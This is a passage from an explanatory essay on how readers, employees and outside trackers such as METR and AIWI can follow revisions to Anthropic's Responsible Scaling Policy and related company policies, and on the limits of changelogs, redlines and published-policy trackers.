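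The log makes small changes much easier to find. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic changed a footnote, narrowing the kinds of insider threat its next security standard had to withstand. It called this a minor revision and began applying the standard to a new model eight days later. A reader could reasonably disagree about how minor the revision was and cite the text in the log, but she couldn't use the log to comment before the change took effect.

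In July 2026 the log listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the policy far more. A redline of a complete rewrite can be unreadable, because almost everything is marked. A table that set each old commitment beside its replacement, with a blank where Anthropic had dropped the commitment, would help more. Redlines also compare each version only with the one before it, so a reader who wants to see the total change should occasionally compare the current version with the first.

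Objections to a published change can still improve the next version. Anthropic wrote that readers of version 3.0 of its policy had noticed two unclear passages, and it clarified both in version 3.1 about five weeks later. It said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance, so this example doesn't show that readers could win back a commitment.

Outside comparisons help when a company's own summary leaves something out. METR first compared companies' safety policies in August 2024, and its December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. These comparisons can show that one company dropped a condition its rivals kept. But Anthropic revises its RSP too often for occasional comparisons to catch each change in time.

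Trackers can also be out of date. The table in AIWI's *AI Companies* lists Anthropic's whistleblowing policy as unpublished, although AIWI reported its publication in December 2025. A tracker that saved each company's policies every day and flagged any difference would catch changes sooner. An employee can do the same for the few rules she cares about by keeping dated copies.

A tracker of published policies can detect a change only after the company publishes it. Anthropic released its revised noncompliance policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, so employees could see the text weeks before outsiders. To get objections before a change takes effect, a company would have to show staff the draft and set a deadline for replies.
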